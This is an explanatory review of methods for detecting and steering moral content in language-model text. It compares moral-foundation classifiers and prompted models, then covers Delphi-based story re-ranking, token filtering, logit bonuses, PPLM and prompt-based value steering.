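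*Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) introduces CHARM, the most recent of these systems. CHARM is built on Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, and is trained in two stages. In the first, the model learns the five foundations from 30% of Mformer's training material and 3,245 multilingual tweets with richer labels. In the second, which uses only those tweets, it learns virtues and vices with three further signals: the words that annotators marked as evidence, a hate-speech label, and scores from eMACD, the lexicon based on morality as cooperation. Both stages together take about an hour on two graphics processors.

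Without the lexicon signal, CHARM's F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on vignettes. Its AUC also fell on those two collections but rose slightly on both sets of rules of thumb. MoralStrength had likewise helped a classifier that used all the words. The choice of training text mattered more. Leaving out the Reddit comments lowered CHARM's average AUC across nine collections from 0.83 to 0.63.

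### Prompted language models

A builder can also skip training and ask a general language model which foundations a text expresses. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked about all five in a single prompt and had the model mark each 1 or 0. On Reddit comments, this raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity, compared with asking about each foundation separately. An appendix gives different scores for asking separately, 0.17 for authority and 0.26 for sanctity, which would make the gain for sanctity about half as large.

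To find out why the combined prompt works, they asked about each foundation separately again, but gave the model the combined prompt's answers for the other four. F1 was 0.09 to 0.29 higher than with plain single questions, about the same gain as with the combined prompt. The foundations often occur together, so knowing that a comment involves care and fairness probably helps the model judge authority. With fine-tuning, however, Nguyen and colleagues found that one network trained to predict all five foundations had an AUC 11% to 19% lower than that of five separate networks.

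Adding definitions, labelled examples or a moral lexicon to the prompt did not significantly improve the results, and asking the model to reason before answering made them worse.

Chen and colleagues then compared their prompt, run on GPT-4o-mini, with Mformer. Mformer did better on the three sources it had been trained on, and the prompt did better on most new ones. Three of Mformer's six authors also worked on MoVa, so the comparison was not made by a rival team. The table gives average AUCs, as compiled by Fu and Rizoiu, on four collections that none of the systems had been trained on.

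| Test collection | Mformer | MoVa prompt | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Rules of thumb about everyday life | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Rules of thumb about chatbot replies | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Vignettes | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

CHARM closes most of the gap that Mformer left, but it does not clearly outperform a small commercial model from 2024 given a short prompt. Newer models may well do better with the same prompt.

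Fine-tuning the language model did not reliably improve it either. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 of Mformer's examples, at a cost of about $39, but the model without fine-tuning, given the prompt, still had the best AUC in 12 of 20 comparisons. Fine-tuning on only 50 or 300 examples often made the model worse on new text. Those examples came from the old domains, so fine-tuning on a few hundred from the new domain might still help.

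### The disagreement of 2025

Three papers from 2025 seem to disagree about whether language models are good at this task, but much of the conflict comes from differences in what each team compared. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, concluded that fine-tuning remains superior to prompting. The same two researchers then reported in *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) that language models outperform most human annotators. MoVa's results favour prompting on new text.

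| | Skórski and Landowska, *The Moral Gap* | Skorski and Landowska, *Beyond Human Judgment* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Tweets and Reddit comments | Tweets, Reddit comments and news | The same three sources, then new domains |
| When annotators disagree | One mark makes a text positive | A statistical model estimates the true label | Probably one mark on the three sources; other rules elsewhere |
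| Main metrics | F1, AUC and error rates | Balanced accuracy | F1 and AUC |
| Language models compared with | A fine-tuned classifier | Individual human annotators | Mformer and other fine-tuned models |
| Result | Classifier ahead | Models usually in the top quarter | Mformer ahead on familiar text, prompt on most new text |

The entry reads "probably" because MoVa's appendix describes a 50% agreement rule, but its label frequencies are identical to Mformer's, which count a label if even one annotator marked it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive texts that a scorer flags and the share of negative texts that it does not flag.

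*The Moral Gap* used DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, as its classifier. DeBERTa's lead over the language models was largest on text like its training data. On Reddit comments about loyalty, it reached an F1 of 0.54, against 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4, but a version trained on tweets reached only 0.39. Across both collections and all five foundations, classifiers trained on one collection and tested on the other beat the best language model in seven of ten comparisons, often narrowly. These results support fine-tuning much less strongly than the paper's headline result, but they still favour the classifier more than MoVa's results do.

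The comparison also gave the classifier an advantage in choosing thresholds. For authority on Reddit, Skórski and Landowska list a miss rate of 0.14 and a recall of 0.64 for the classifier. At any given threshold, the two must add up to 1, so these figures seem to come from different thresholds, each suited to its metric. The language models answered only yes or no, so all their metrics came from a single operating point.

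How a study handles disagreement has an even larger effect. In *The Moral Gap*, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5% of the Reddit comments that expressed sanctity, but in *Beyond Human Judgment* it missed 7.9% on the same collection. The prompts differed somewhat, but the main difference was which comments counted as expressing sanctity.

*Beyond Human Judgment* estimates each annotator's reliability along with the true labels, a method known as the Dawid–Skene model. The probability that text i truly has label k is

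Pr(zᵢ = k) ∝ π_k × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here π_k is how common label k is, and θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) is the probability that annotator j answers yᵢⱼ when the true label is k. Suppose 20% of texts express care, and each of three annotators marks half of those texts and 10% of the others. If only one annotator marks a text, the score for care is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the score against is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.065. The probability of care is then 0.025 / 0.090, or 28%. If two mark it, the probability rises to 78%, but the one-mark rule would label the text positive in both cases.

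The invented rates are close to the averages in the study, where humans missed 52.7% of moral content and raised false alarms on 10.1% of the rest. The language models missed 19.4% and raised false alarms on 16.1%. But Skorski and Landowska entered each language model as an additional annotator, so its answers helped determine the labels they judged it against. In the example with one mark out of three, a "yes" from a language model with those average error rates raises the probability of care from 28% to 66%. Some of the models' apparent superiority may come from this influence on the labels.

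The two researchers asked an independent expert about posts in which a model had marked many more foundations than the humans, and the expert mostly agreed with the model's labels. But in one of their examples, Claude marked all five foundations in a Reddit comment about a therapist who had disclosed a secret. It included sanctity because the comment supposedly treats confidentiality as sacred. A builder cannot use an evaluator that finds every foundation in a text to check whether an argument relies on loyalty rather than fairness.

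A fine-tuned classifier is likely to work better if the builder has thousands of labels from the domain. A prompted model that covers all the moral foundations in one question is a sensible starting point for a new domain with few labels. Either one still needs to be tested on text from the domain where it will be used.

### How often scorers agree with people exactly

Greco and colleagues needed a scorer for their experiments on how language models rewrite moral text, so they tested lexicons and classifiers on the same 80,700 texts. The texts came from five collections, and humans had marked each one with at least one moral foundation. The researchers counted a foundation as present if its score was above 0.5. A text was a match only if the scorer's foundations were exactly the ones humans had marked, so finding care but missing fairness counted as a failure.

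| Scorer | Matches, all 80,700 texts | Matches, 45,245 texts outside MoralBERT's training sources |
|---|---|---|
| MoralStrength | 1,199 (1.5%) | 670 (1.5%) |
| Embedding-based dictionary | 4,727 (5.9%) | 2,378 (5.3%) |
| ME2-BERT | 10,490 (13.0%) | 6,332 (14.0%) |
| MoralBERT | 10,767 (13.3%) | 5,711 (12.6%) |

MoralBERT comes first overall, but it was trained on tweets and Reddit comments from two of the five collections. ME2-BERT, which was not trained on those two, leads on each of the other three. The 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary for a cosine or a rescaled word rating, so it probably exaggerates the gap between lexicons and classifiers. A threshold chosen for each scorer would be fairer. Even the best scorers failed to reproduce the full human label on about 87% of the texts, which is a good reason to check a published classifier before relying on it.

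### Checking a classifier on a new domain

A few hundred labelled passages are enough for a useful check. For example, a clinic could use them to test whether a classifier recognizes care in texts about drug treatment.

1. Collect about 300 passages at random, including output from the generator, since that is what the classifier will have to score. Favouring passages with high scores yields more positives, but it distorts the error rates unless the builder weights each passage by the inverse of its chance of selection.
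2. Have three people label every passage without seeing the scores. Decide beforehand how many must agree, and keep the individual labels to see how often people disagree with each other.
3. Use 100 passages to choose a threshold for each foundation and apply it unchanged to the other 200. Fu and Rizoiu followed this rule for all the systems they compared.
4. Count the four possible outcomes for each foundation, and read the passages behind the errors.

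The invented results below are for care in the 200 test passages.

| | Classifier flags care | Classifier does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators see care | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Annotators do not | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Precision is 40/60 = 0.67, recall is 40/50 = 0.80, and the false-alarm rate is 20/150 = 0.13. This precision applies only if care is as common in the system's passages as it is in the sample. If just 5% of the system's passages express care and the error rates stay the same, 1,000 passages will contain 50 with care. The classifier will correctly flag 40 of those and wrongly flag about 127 others, so precision will fall to 0.24, meaning about three in four flags will be wrong.

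The sample size also limits what the clinic can conclude. With 50 positive passages, a recall of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.89. If only five passages expressed sanctity and the classifier found four, recall would still be 0.80, but the interval would be about 0.38 to 0.96. Fu and Rizoiu had the same problem when they checked CHARM against three annotators on 100 tweets about COVID-19. The average AUC was 0.84. Purity had an AUC of 1.00, but only five tweets expressed it, and only two expressed fairness. For rare foundations, the clinic would need more passages, or should draw no conclusion about how well the classifier detects them.

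If the classifier will be used to evaluate generators, the builder should also split the table by the system that wrote each passage. Suppose 75 of the 150 passages without care came from a generator with a list of care words in its prompt, and 75 from the same generator without the list. If 16 of the 20 false alarms fall in the first group, the false-alarm rate is 21% in that group and 5% in the second. The word list would then appear to produce a gain of 16 percentage points on passages in which the annotators saw no care. In that case the clinic should use human labels to compare the two versions, or find a classifier whose errors do not depend on vocabulary.

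## Using a moral score to choose among candidate words and passages

A builder with a tested scorer can use its scores to choose among a generator's candidate texts without changing the generator. The candidates can be whole passages, source sentences or single words. Choosing among smaller units gives finer control but requires scoring unfinished text.

### Re-ranking stories with Delphi

Delphi is a model that predicts whether people would call an action good, bad or a matter of discretion. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations, and its answers matched the crowd's labels on 92.8% of unseen examples. They then used Delphi to guide GPT-2 large, an early language model they had fine-tuned to write five-sentence stories.

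1. The generator receives the first sentence of a story and proposes five versions of the next one.
2. Delphi scores the story so far with each version added. The score is the probability that the text is morally positive minus the probability that it is negative.
3. The program keeps the version with the highest score. If several score above 0.999, it picks one of them at random to keep the stories varied.
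4. The program repeats these steps until the story has five sentences.

Choosing after every sentence lets later sentences build on an acceptable premise, but it requires 20 generated sentences and 20 runs of Delphi per story. Writing five complete stories and ranking them once would require the same 20 sentences but only five runs. The difference matters because Delphi has 11 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as GPT-2 large.

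The experiment used 100 opening sentences and three baselines. The first two were greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, and beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. The third used the same re-ranking procedure with a sentiment classifier in place of Delphi. Three people rated each story.

| Rating (higher is better) | Delphi | Sentiment classifier | Beam search | Greedy decoding |
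|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 51.3 | 39.3 | 28.0 | 32.7 |
| Fairness | 36.3 | 28.7 | 31.0 | 28.7 |
| Loyalty | 36.7 | 32.0 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| Sanctity | 43.7 | 39.0 | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Effect on the characters | 64.2 | 51.0 | 38.8 | 26.8 |
| Language quality | 63.6 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 55.0 |

The sentiment classifier is the most informative baseline because, like Delphi, it chose among five candidates. Delphi's lead over it was statistically significant for care, fairness and the effect on the characters, but not for loyalty or sanctity. The raters did not score authority. Language quality hardly changed because the generator still wrote every sentence in its usual way, which is a strength of re-ranking.

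Some of the gain probably comes from happier plots. One story began with Craig, who used to play darts. In the beam search version, he lost every match and gave up, while in the Delphi version he won a tournament. The Delphi version is happier, but losing at darts is not a moral failing. Another story shows a difference closer to what the builders wanted. With the sentiment classifier, it ended with a boy happy to have made other children jealous, while with Delphi it ended with him asking his parents for permission to play.

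Re-ranking can only select from the candidates the generator produces. If one candidate in twenty handles a difficult scene well, a batch of five will include such a candidate only 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Raising that chance to 90% takes 45 candidates, and larger batches also make it more likely that re-ranking will select a text whose score is too high.

### Objections to Delphi's judgements

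A re-ranker applies its scorer's moral judgements to every sentence, so errors in those judgements affect the story. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi with psychologists' questionnaires and short cases. Sixteen cases described odd but harmless behaviour, such as a man putting ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. People had rated these cases 0.2 on average, on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi labelled 11 of them wrong and none discretionary. A story generator that relied on Delphi would tend to exclude harmless eccentric characters.

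Delphi's answers were also inconsistent. They endorsed none of the statements that justify harming one person for a greater good, but they did endorse diverting a runaway streetcar to kill one worker instead of five. Jiang and colleagues report similar lapses, including the answer that genocide is "okay" if it creates jobs. Re-ranking with such scores can therefore select a candidate because of an irrelevant phrase.

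The other objection is that Delphi seems to reflect one group's morality. Fraser and colleagues found that it ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, as young, educated, liberal Americans tend to do. The people who labelled its training data seem to have come largely from that group. An early version classified abortion as murder and a later one classified it as acceptable, although 39% of Americans in a 2021 poll wanted it to be illegal in all or most cases. Using either judgment to choose text would impose one side of this dispute on every story the system generated.

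In a revised version of their 2021 paper on Delphi, Jiang and colleagues respond to criticisms similar to those of Fraser and colleagues, though not point by point. They compare Delphi to an opinion survey, which can report what most people believe without endorsing it. That defence works for a system that only reports judgements, but a re-ranker acts on them by discarding the sentences that the majority would dislike. Fraser and colleagues illustrate the problem with a large experiment on self-driving cars, in which most participants preferred that the car hit an overweight person rather than an athlete, a preference that nobody should build into a car.

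Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, acknowledge that the judgements came mainly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States. They defend mixing morality with convention by citing psychologists who find no coherent distinction between the two. Those psychologists may be right, but Delphi had a label for matters of discretion and did not use it for the salad.

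### Filtering source material in the Moral Debater

A system can also use a moral score to choose its source material. The system in *The Moral Debater* filtered news sentences by moral foundation before arranging them into an argument. To train the filter, Alshomary and colleagues used the 230,000 Reddit texts they had labelled automatically with the help of a lexicon. The texts covered eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy. The researchers trained BERT on six of the topics and used the other two to check its progress.

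For each topic, the system ran four searches that returned up to 10,000 sentences each. The classifier assigned a moral foundation to a sentence when that foundation's probability exceeded 0.5, and further filters kept only sentences that were probably claims or evidence. The moral step takes little compute, since it runs a small classifier once per sentence, but it needs a large collection of text that covers the topic from several moral angles.

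The team generated three versions of arguments for and against ten issues. One version was meant to stress care and fairness, another loyalty, authority and purity, and the third had no moral filter. Two of the authors then marked the moral foundations they found in the arguments. Three liberals and three conservatives ranked the three versions of each argument by effectiveness, with 1 as the best.

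| Version | Care and fairness found | Loyalty, authority and purity found | Mean rank, liberals | Mean rank, conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | 53% | 47% | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | 33% | 66% | 2.17 | 2.23 |
| No moral filter | 32% | 68% | 2.03 | 2.13 |

Both groups preferred the care and fairness version, conservatives even more than liberals. However, the filter had barely worked for the loyalty, authority and purity version. Its arguments contained about the same mix of values as the unfiltered ones, although loyalty rose from 4% to 10%. The study therefore could not show how conservatives respond to arguments that really do rest on those values, and it is not good evidence against matching arguments to an audience's politics.

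The classifier's misses are a likely cause. On the 220 hand-labelled arguments, it missed care or fairness in about 45% of those that expressed them. Sentences with such missed values would pass a filter meant to exclude them. A better classifier would help, and so would checking the finished arguments before asking readers to rank them.

### Rejecting the next word with a moral direction

A filter can also act before a sentence is complete. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, built a scorer for this purpose from a list of verbs. The printed list has 64 verbs, although the main text gives the number as 54. They cover things to do, such as "smile" and "comfort", things not to do, such as "poison" and "lie", and neutral actions, such as "eat".

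They put each verb into ten question templates, including "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and used a version of BERT to turn the questions into vectors. Averaging the ten vectors gave one vector uᵢ per verb. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If ū is the average of all the verb vectors, the first principal component m is the direction of length one that maximizes

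Σᵢ ((uᵢ − ū) · m)²

Suppose four verbs had the two-number vectors (3, 1) for "smile", (3, −1) for "help", (−3, 1) for "steal" and (−3, −1) for "kill". Their average is (0, 0). The squared distances from it add up to 36 along the horizontal axis and 4 along the vertical, so the first component is the horizontal axis, (1, 0), and it accounts for 90% of the variation. A new phrase with the vector (−2, 4) would score −2, on the same side as "steal" and "kill". In the real vectors, which have hundreds of numbers, the first component accounted for only 26% of the variation.

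The verbs are not labelled as good or bad, so the calculation yields a moral direction only because the researchers chose verbs that differ mainly in how people judge them. With the chosen list, the scores for about 105 actions and phrases had a correlation of 0.78 with 29 students' answers. Three lists of randomly chosen common verbs gave correlations of 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. The method can therefore extend a small word list to phrases not on it, but a poor list can make the method useless.

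Even the good list produced some strange scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, "eating meat" scored −0.6, while respondents recruited online rated it 0.8. "Helping old people" scored 0.1, while the respondents rated it 0.9.

Schramowski and colleagues controlled GPT-2 by filtering a shortlist of its most probable next tokens. Their program added each token to the text so far, scored the whole text, and removed the token from the shortlist if the score fell below a threshold. It always kept at least five tokens, even if all five scored badly, so that GPT-2 could continue.

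They tested the filter on 100,000 sentence openings, some of them already toxic. GPT-2 generated several continuations of each, and a commercial toxicity detector rated them. The table gives the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

| System | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original settings | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2, original settings, with a list of banned words | 0.81 | 0.42 |
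| GPT-2, new settings, no moral filter | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| New settings, threshold −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| New settings, threshold 0 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| New settings, threshold 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

The new settings gave the generator a longer shortlist, which alone reduced toxicity. Measured against that baseline, toxicity for toxic openings fell from 0.71 to 0.31, which is still a large improvement. Banning a list of words reduced toxicity far less, probably because a text can insult someone without using any of them.

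These figures measure only toxicity, not how the filter affected the sense of the text. For the opening "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an", the filtered continuations at a threshold of 0.5 included "angel in my life" and "honest person". Both are polite, but neither fits an opening that clearly leads to a complaint.

A word-by-word filter may also block harmless phrases because it scores each word before the next one appears. The moral direction gave "killing" a score of −0.9 but "killing time" a score of 0.4. Filtering a 100-token passage this way, with 50 tokens on each shortlist, requires 5,000 runs of BERT, whereas ranking five finished passages requires five.

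### Adding a lexicon bonus to the probabilities

A lexicon avoids most of that cost because a program can look up every word's score in advance. It adds the score to the numbers zᵢ, called logits, from which the generator computes its probabilities:

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + λbᵢ

Here bᵢ is the lexicon's score for word i, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. At λ = 1, it is the same as in the earlier example of the found wallet.

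Suppose the text so far is "When he missed two appointments, the clinic", and the generator is choosing among five words. The probabilities and care scores below are invented.

| Next word | Care score | Original probability | Strength λ = 1 | Strength λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| called | 0 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| dropped | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| helped | 1 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| fined | −1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | Under 0.01 |
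| loved | 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

At strength 1 the change is reasonable. "Helped" becomes more than twice as likely, and "fined" nearly disappears. At strength 3 the most likely continuation is "the clinic loved", which hardly makes sense. The lexicon score doesn't reflect this damage. The average care score of the next word rises from 0.03 to 0.41 at strength 1 and 1.43 at strength 3, so a builder who chose the strength with the highest score would get the worst text.

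Even the moderate setting has two faults. Calling a patient who has missed appointments is probably the most caring response here, but "called" has no moral score, so it becomes less likely relative to "helped". "Dropped" means the clinic abandoned him, yet its probability barely falls. Both words get their moral meaning from the situation. A domain lexicon for clinics could list "dropped" as a vice, but it would then also penalize "his blood pressure dropped".

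### Bags of words and required words

Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a method that Dathathri and colleagues published in 2020, makes the push depend more on context. The user supplies a bag of words, which is simply a list without weights, and the method tries to raise the total probability of the list:

log P_B = log Σ pᵢ, summed over the words i in the bag B

1. The generator computes its probabilities for the next word.
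2. The program calculates how small changes to the generator's internal states would affect log P_B.
3. It moves those states a little in the direction that increases log P_B, with a penalty for straying far from the original probabilities.
4. After a few such moves, the generator recomputes its probabilities and the program draws the next word.

The change is temporary and does not alter the generator's parameters. It also favours listed words that already fit the context. If the push acted directly on the logits, its size for a word in the bag would be pᵢ/P_B − pᵢ. With "helped" and "loved" in the bag, P_B is 0.16 in the clinic example, so the push is 0.79 for "helped" and 0.05 for "loved". A fixed bonus would push both words equally or, with the scores above, favour "loved". Repeated or large changes can still produce text that keeps repeating the listed words.

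PPLM can also use a trained classifier in place of the bag. Schramowski and colleagues report that this version reduced the share of toxic openings with a toxic continuation from 0.87 to 0.49 in the toxicity test, though the figure is based on only 10,000 of the 100,000 openings. PPLM is much slower than adding a bonus because each new word requires several extra forward and backward passes through the generator.

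Neither a bonus nor PPLM guarantees that any particular word will appear. NeuroLogic Decoding, published in 2021, lets the user state requirements as logical clauses, for example:

(help OR support) AND (NOT punish)

The program runs a beam search, keeping several partial texts at once. At each step it extends all of them, removes those that contain a forbidden word or have become too improbable, and groups the rest by the clauses they already satisfy. It keeps the best texts from each group so that more ordinary texts don't displace one containing a required but unusual word. It also gives partial texts a bonus for progress towards an unmet requirement. The search takes roughly as much computation as generating as many texts as the beam holds, and it needs no second model.

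The requirements apply to words regardless of how a sentence uses them. "The clinic refused to help him" satisfies the requirements in the example, while "The clinic does not punish patients who relapse" violates them. Constraints are therefore better for ensuring that a hospital leaflet includes the name of a helpline than for making it sound compassionate.

### Use with current models

The experiments with GPT-2 are a poor guide to how much these methods would improve a current model, though the algorithms are still more useful than the results. GPT-2 continued whatever text it received, while current chat models have been trained extensively to follow instructions and avoid abuse.

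Re-ranking is still common, usually under the name best-of-n sampling. The scorer is now more often a reward model trained on human preferences, or a second language model, than a system like Delphi. Re-ranking needs only finished text, so it works with commercial models whose internals developers cannot access. Schramowski and colleagues could not apply their word filter to GPT-3 because they lacked this access. Filtering sources also works with closed models, since a classifier can select retrieved passages before they enter the prompt.

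Constrained decoding is also used regularly, mainly to make output follow a fixed format, such as a form that another program has to read. A rule can fully check whether text follows a format, but not whether it is compassionate. Fixed bonuses are easy to add to any model with downloadable weights, and some commercial interfaces have offered them for selected tokens.

PPLM is now mostly of historical interest. Developers who want to influence a model's internal states usually prefer steering vectors, which they can compute once and reuse for every word. Many developers put the moral instruction in the prompt instead of adjusting the probabilities.

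## Giving the model moral instructions or a list of moral words

Putting the moral standard in the prompt doesn't require access to the model's internals or scoring during generation, so it works with any chat model. The prompt can contain a general instruction, a set of principles, a profile of weighted values or a list of words. A clinic writing a leaflet for patients who have missed appointments could try any of these invented prompts.

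| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| General instruction | "Write the leaflet with compassion." |
| Principles | "Do not blame patients. Explain how to rebook before you mention any fee." |
| Value profile | "Weigh these values: care 0.5, respect 0.3, honesty 0.2." |
| Word list | "Use as many of these words as possible: support, welcome, recover, safe." |

The principles govern how the leaflet treats patients. The word list has the same weakness as the required words in NeuroLogic Decoding, since "We cannot support or welcome patients who miss two appointments" uses two words from the list while turning patients away.

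### Asking for a value by name

In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) tested about the simplest prompt possible, a request for a short response aligned with a named value. The values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include benevolence, security and conformity. A 13-billion-parameter model without safety training continued 1,000 everyday dialogues, first when asked only for a short response and then with the value added to the request. A classifier checked whether the value was present before and after. Abbo and Belpaeme gave 1 point for gaining or keeping the value, −1 for losing it and −0.5 for never acquiring it, then rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1.

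Naming the value in the prompt raised the average score from 0.57 to 0.83. Self-direction rose most, from 0.39 to 0.85, and conformity least, from 0.44 to 0.54. However, the classifier's own F1 was only 0.66, and it may have scored replies higher for repeating the value's name, which only the second prompt included.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) reports an earlier experiment that found no such control. When the names of Schwartz's values were added to questions from his questionnaire, the names of unrelated values changed the models' answers more than the name of the relevant one. The results may differ because a value's name alone is a weaker cue than an instruction to follow that value, but the two experiments also used different models and kinds of question.

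Newer models also respond to instructions about how strongly to hold a value. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to answer 500 prompts as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given value. They tested 32 values, duties and rights, including the moral foundations. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4 shifted most in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude-4 shifted little, especially when the prompt asked them to reject benevolence, which is resistance many developers would want. Conformity hardly shifted, as in Abbo and Belpaeme's experiment. The largest shifts became smaller when the prompt gave sample texts instead of a description.

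Combining values was less predictable. The effects of two similar values roughly added up, but when two values were opposed, one tended to outweigh the other. When Kim and colleagues specified five values at different strengths, the one marked strongest dominated, and the values marked for rejection mostly weakened rather than reversed. A builder who asks for a precise mixture should therefore expect text that mainly reflects the strongest value.

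Kim's team measured strength by having a judge model rank each answer among reference texts, because direct ratings are unstable. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed on the sign for 48% of the items, compared with 29% when they used ranking. Ranking still produces frequent disagreement, but it is worth trying before asking a chatbot to rate how caring a text is on such a scale.

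*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 prompting styles and found that compact prompts with examples outperformed complex multi-stage ones. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts based on value systems and ethical theories improved the moral decisions of 12 open models, and that prompt quality mattered more than model size. Both papers concern judgements about moral cases and safety, so they are only indirect evidence about writing leaflets or stories.

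### Revising, rewriting and continuing a text

Much everyday use of language models consists of editing text that someone else wrote. Greco and colleagues measured what this does to moral content. They gave 12 open models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters 20,980 short texts, half of them moral and half non-moral according to human annotators. Four of the models were versions that developers had altered to stop them refusing requests. Each model had to revise, rewrite or continue the text under one of these instructions:

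- no mention of morality;
- emphasize any moral dimension in the text, or return the text unchanged if it has none;
- intensify a named foundation that the text already contains;
- diminish that foundation.

The classifier ME2-BERT scored all five foundations before and after. For a foundation with score x, the team calculated

φ(x) = x + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−10(x − 0.5)))

and defined the moral shift as the average of φ(after) − φ(before) over the five foundations. The second term gives extra weight to changes near 0.5, where a foundation switches from absent to present. If care rises from 0.4 to 0.6, φ rises by 0.43. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.3, φ rises by only 0.25. The table gives the median shift across the 12 models.

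| Instruction | Revise | Rewrite | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of morality | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Emphasize any moral dimension | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Intensify a named foundation | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Diminish a named foundation | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.11 |

Without a moral instruction, revising and rewriting left the overall level almost unchanged. The order of the foundations changed somewhat, with 8% to 22% of pairs swapping places after a revision. Continuing a text raised the level even without a moral instruction, and some continuations of non-moral texts introduced authority and loyalty.

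Asking the models to emphasize moral content worked, but they also added many moral expressions to texts that had no moral content, even though the prompt told them to return such texts unchanged. A clinic that ran its website through this prompt might find an appeal to respect the staff added to its opening hours.

Asking for one foundation was not very precise either, judging by Greco and colleagues' formula, although they describe the effect as localized. The named foundation was already present, with a score of at least 0.5, so raising it to 1 could add at most 0.15 to the average. The median shift for revision was 0.39. Most of that must have come from the other four foundations, unless ME2-BERT scored the revised texts incorrectly. A request for more loyalty may therefore also increase care and authority.

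The same arithmetic partly explains why telling models to diminish moral content appears to have so little effect. In a text where only care is present, at 0.9, removing it completely would lower the average by 0.28, whereas adding the absent foundations could raise it by much more. Even so, the median fall was less than half of 0.28. Two models, EuroLLM and Aya, raised the moral level when told to lower it.

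The team measured all these shifts with one classifier, ME2-BERT, and used only original texts for which the classifier's labels exactly matched the human ones. No human labelled the edited versions. But plain revision produced almost no shift, which suggests that ME2-BERT does not find moral content in a sentence merely because a machine has reworded it. A smaller test with GPT-4o gave similar results, particularly for the first two instructions.

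### Moral principles against random adjectives

A prompt with ten moral principles might change the output because it is long and contains ten instructions, whatever the principles are. To check this, Balaji, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Encoding Values*, wrote seven prompts of matched length, each with ten principles. Five expressed moral outlooks: intersectional feminism, ecological justice, Indigenous sovereignty, universal human rights and Ubuntu, an African philosophy that ties personhood to relationships with others. One was neutral, and the last was a placebo made from random adjectives. They call the prompts constitutions. Developers also use that word for documents they train models on, but here the principles appeared only in the prompt.

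Four models answered 100 questions under each prompt, for 2,800 answers in all. The questions covered everyday advice, policy scenarios, moral dilemmas and rewriting. The moral prompts brought the answers closer to the writings associated with each outlook, and a language model also rated the answers as more authentic, helpful and safe. Toxicity did not increase. The effects were strongest on morally charged tasks, and the placebo produced no such gains.

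This is good evidence that the content of the principles matters and that length alone does not produce the effect. But the effect could still come from the vocabulary of the principles. One of the four measures was the share of marker words in the answer, and another was similarity in meaning to the outlook's core texts. An answer that borrowed "interdependence" and "community" from the Ubuntu prompt could score well on both without giving different advice. None of the prompts listed an outlook's typical words without its principles. If such a prompt worked equally well, the vocabulary would be responsible for the gain.

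### Value profiles for disputed cases

Principles fix one moral outlook for every answer, but on questions where reasonable people disagree, a developer may want the answers to reflect that disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset to study this, with 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and 51,776 verdicts and explanations from commenters. The team had a language model retell each post without the forum's typical wording so that the tested models would be less likely to recall the original thread.

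They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts and compared the shares that found the conduct acceptable:

gap = | share of people − share of model answers |

The gap between commenters and a model is 35 percentage points if 55% of commenters accept someone's refusal to pay for a brother's degree and the model accepts it in 90% of its answers. This gap averaged 25 points for the best single models and 22 for a council that pooled answers from different models. It was small when nearly all commenters agreed. When they were almost evenly split, it grew to about 30 points for the council and 34 for the GPT models, which tended to keep giving the same verdict.

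The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values.

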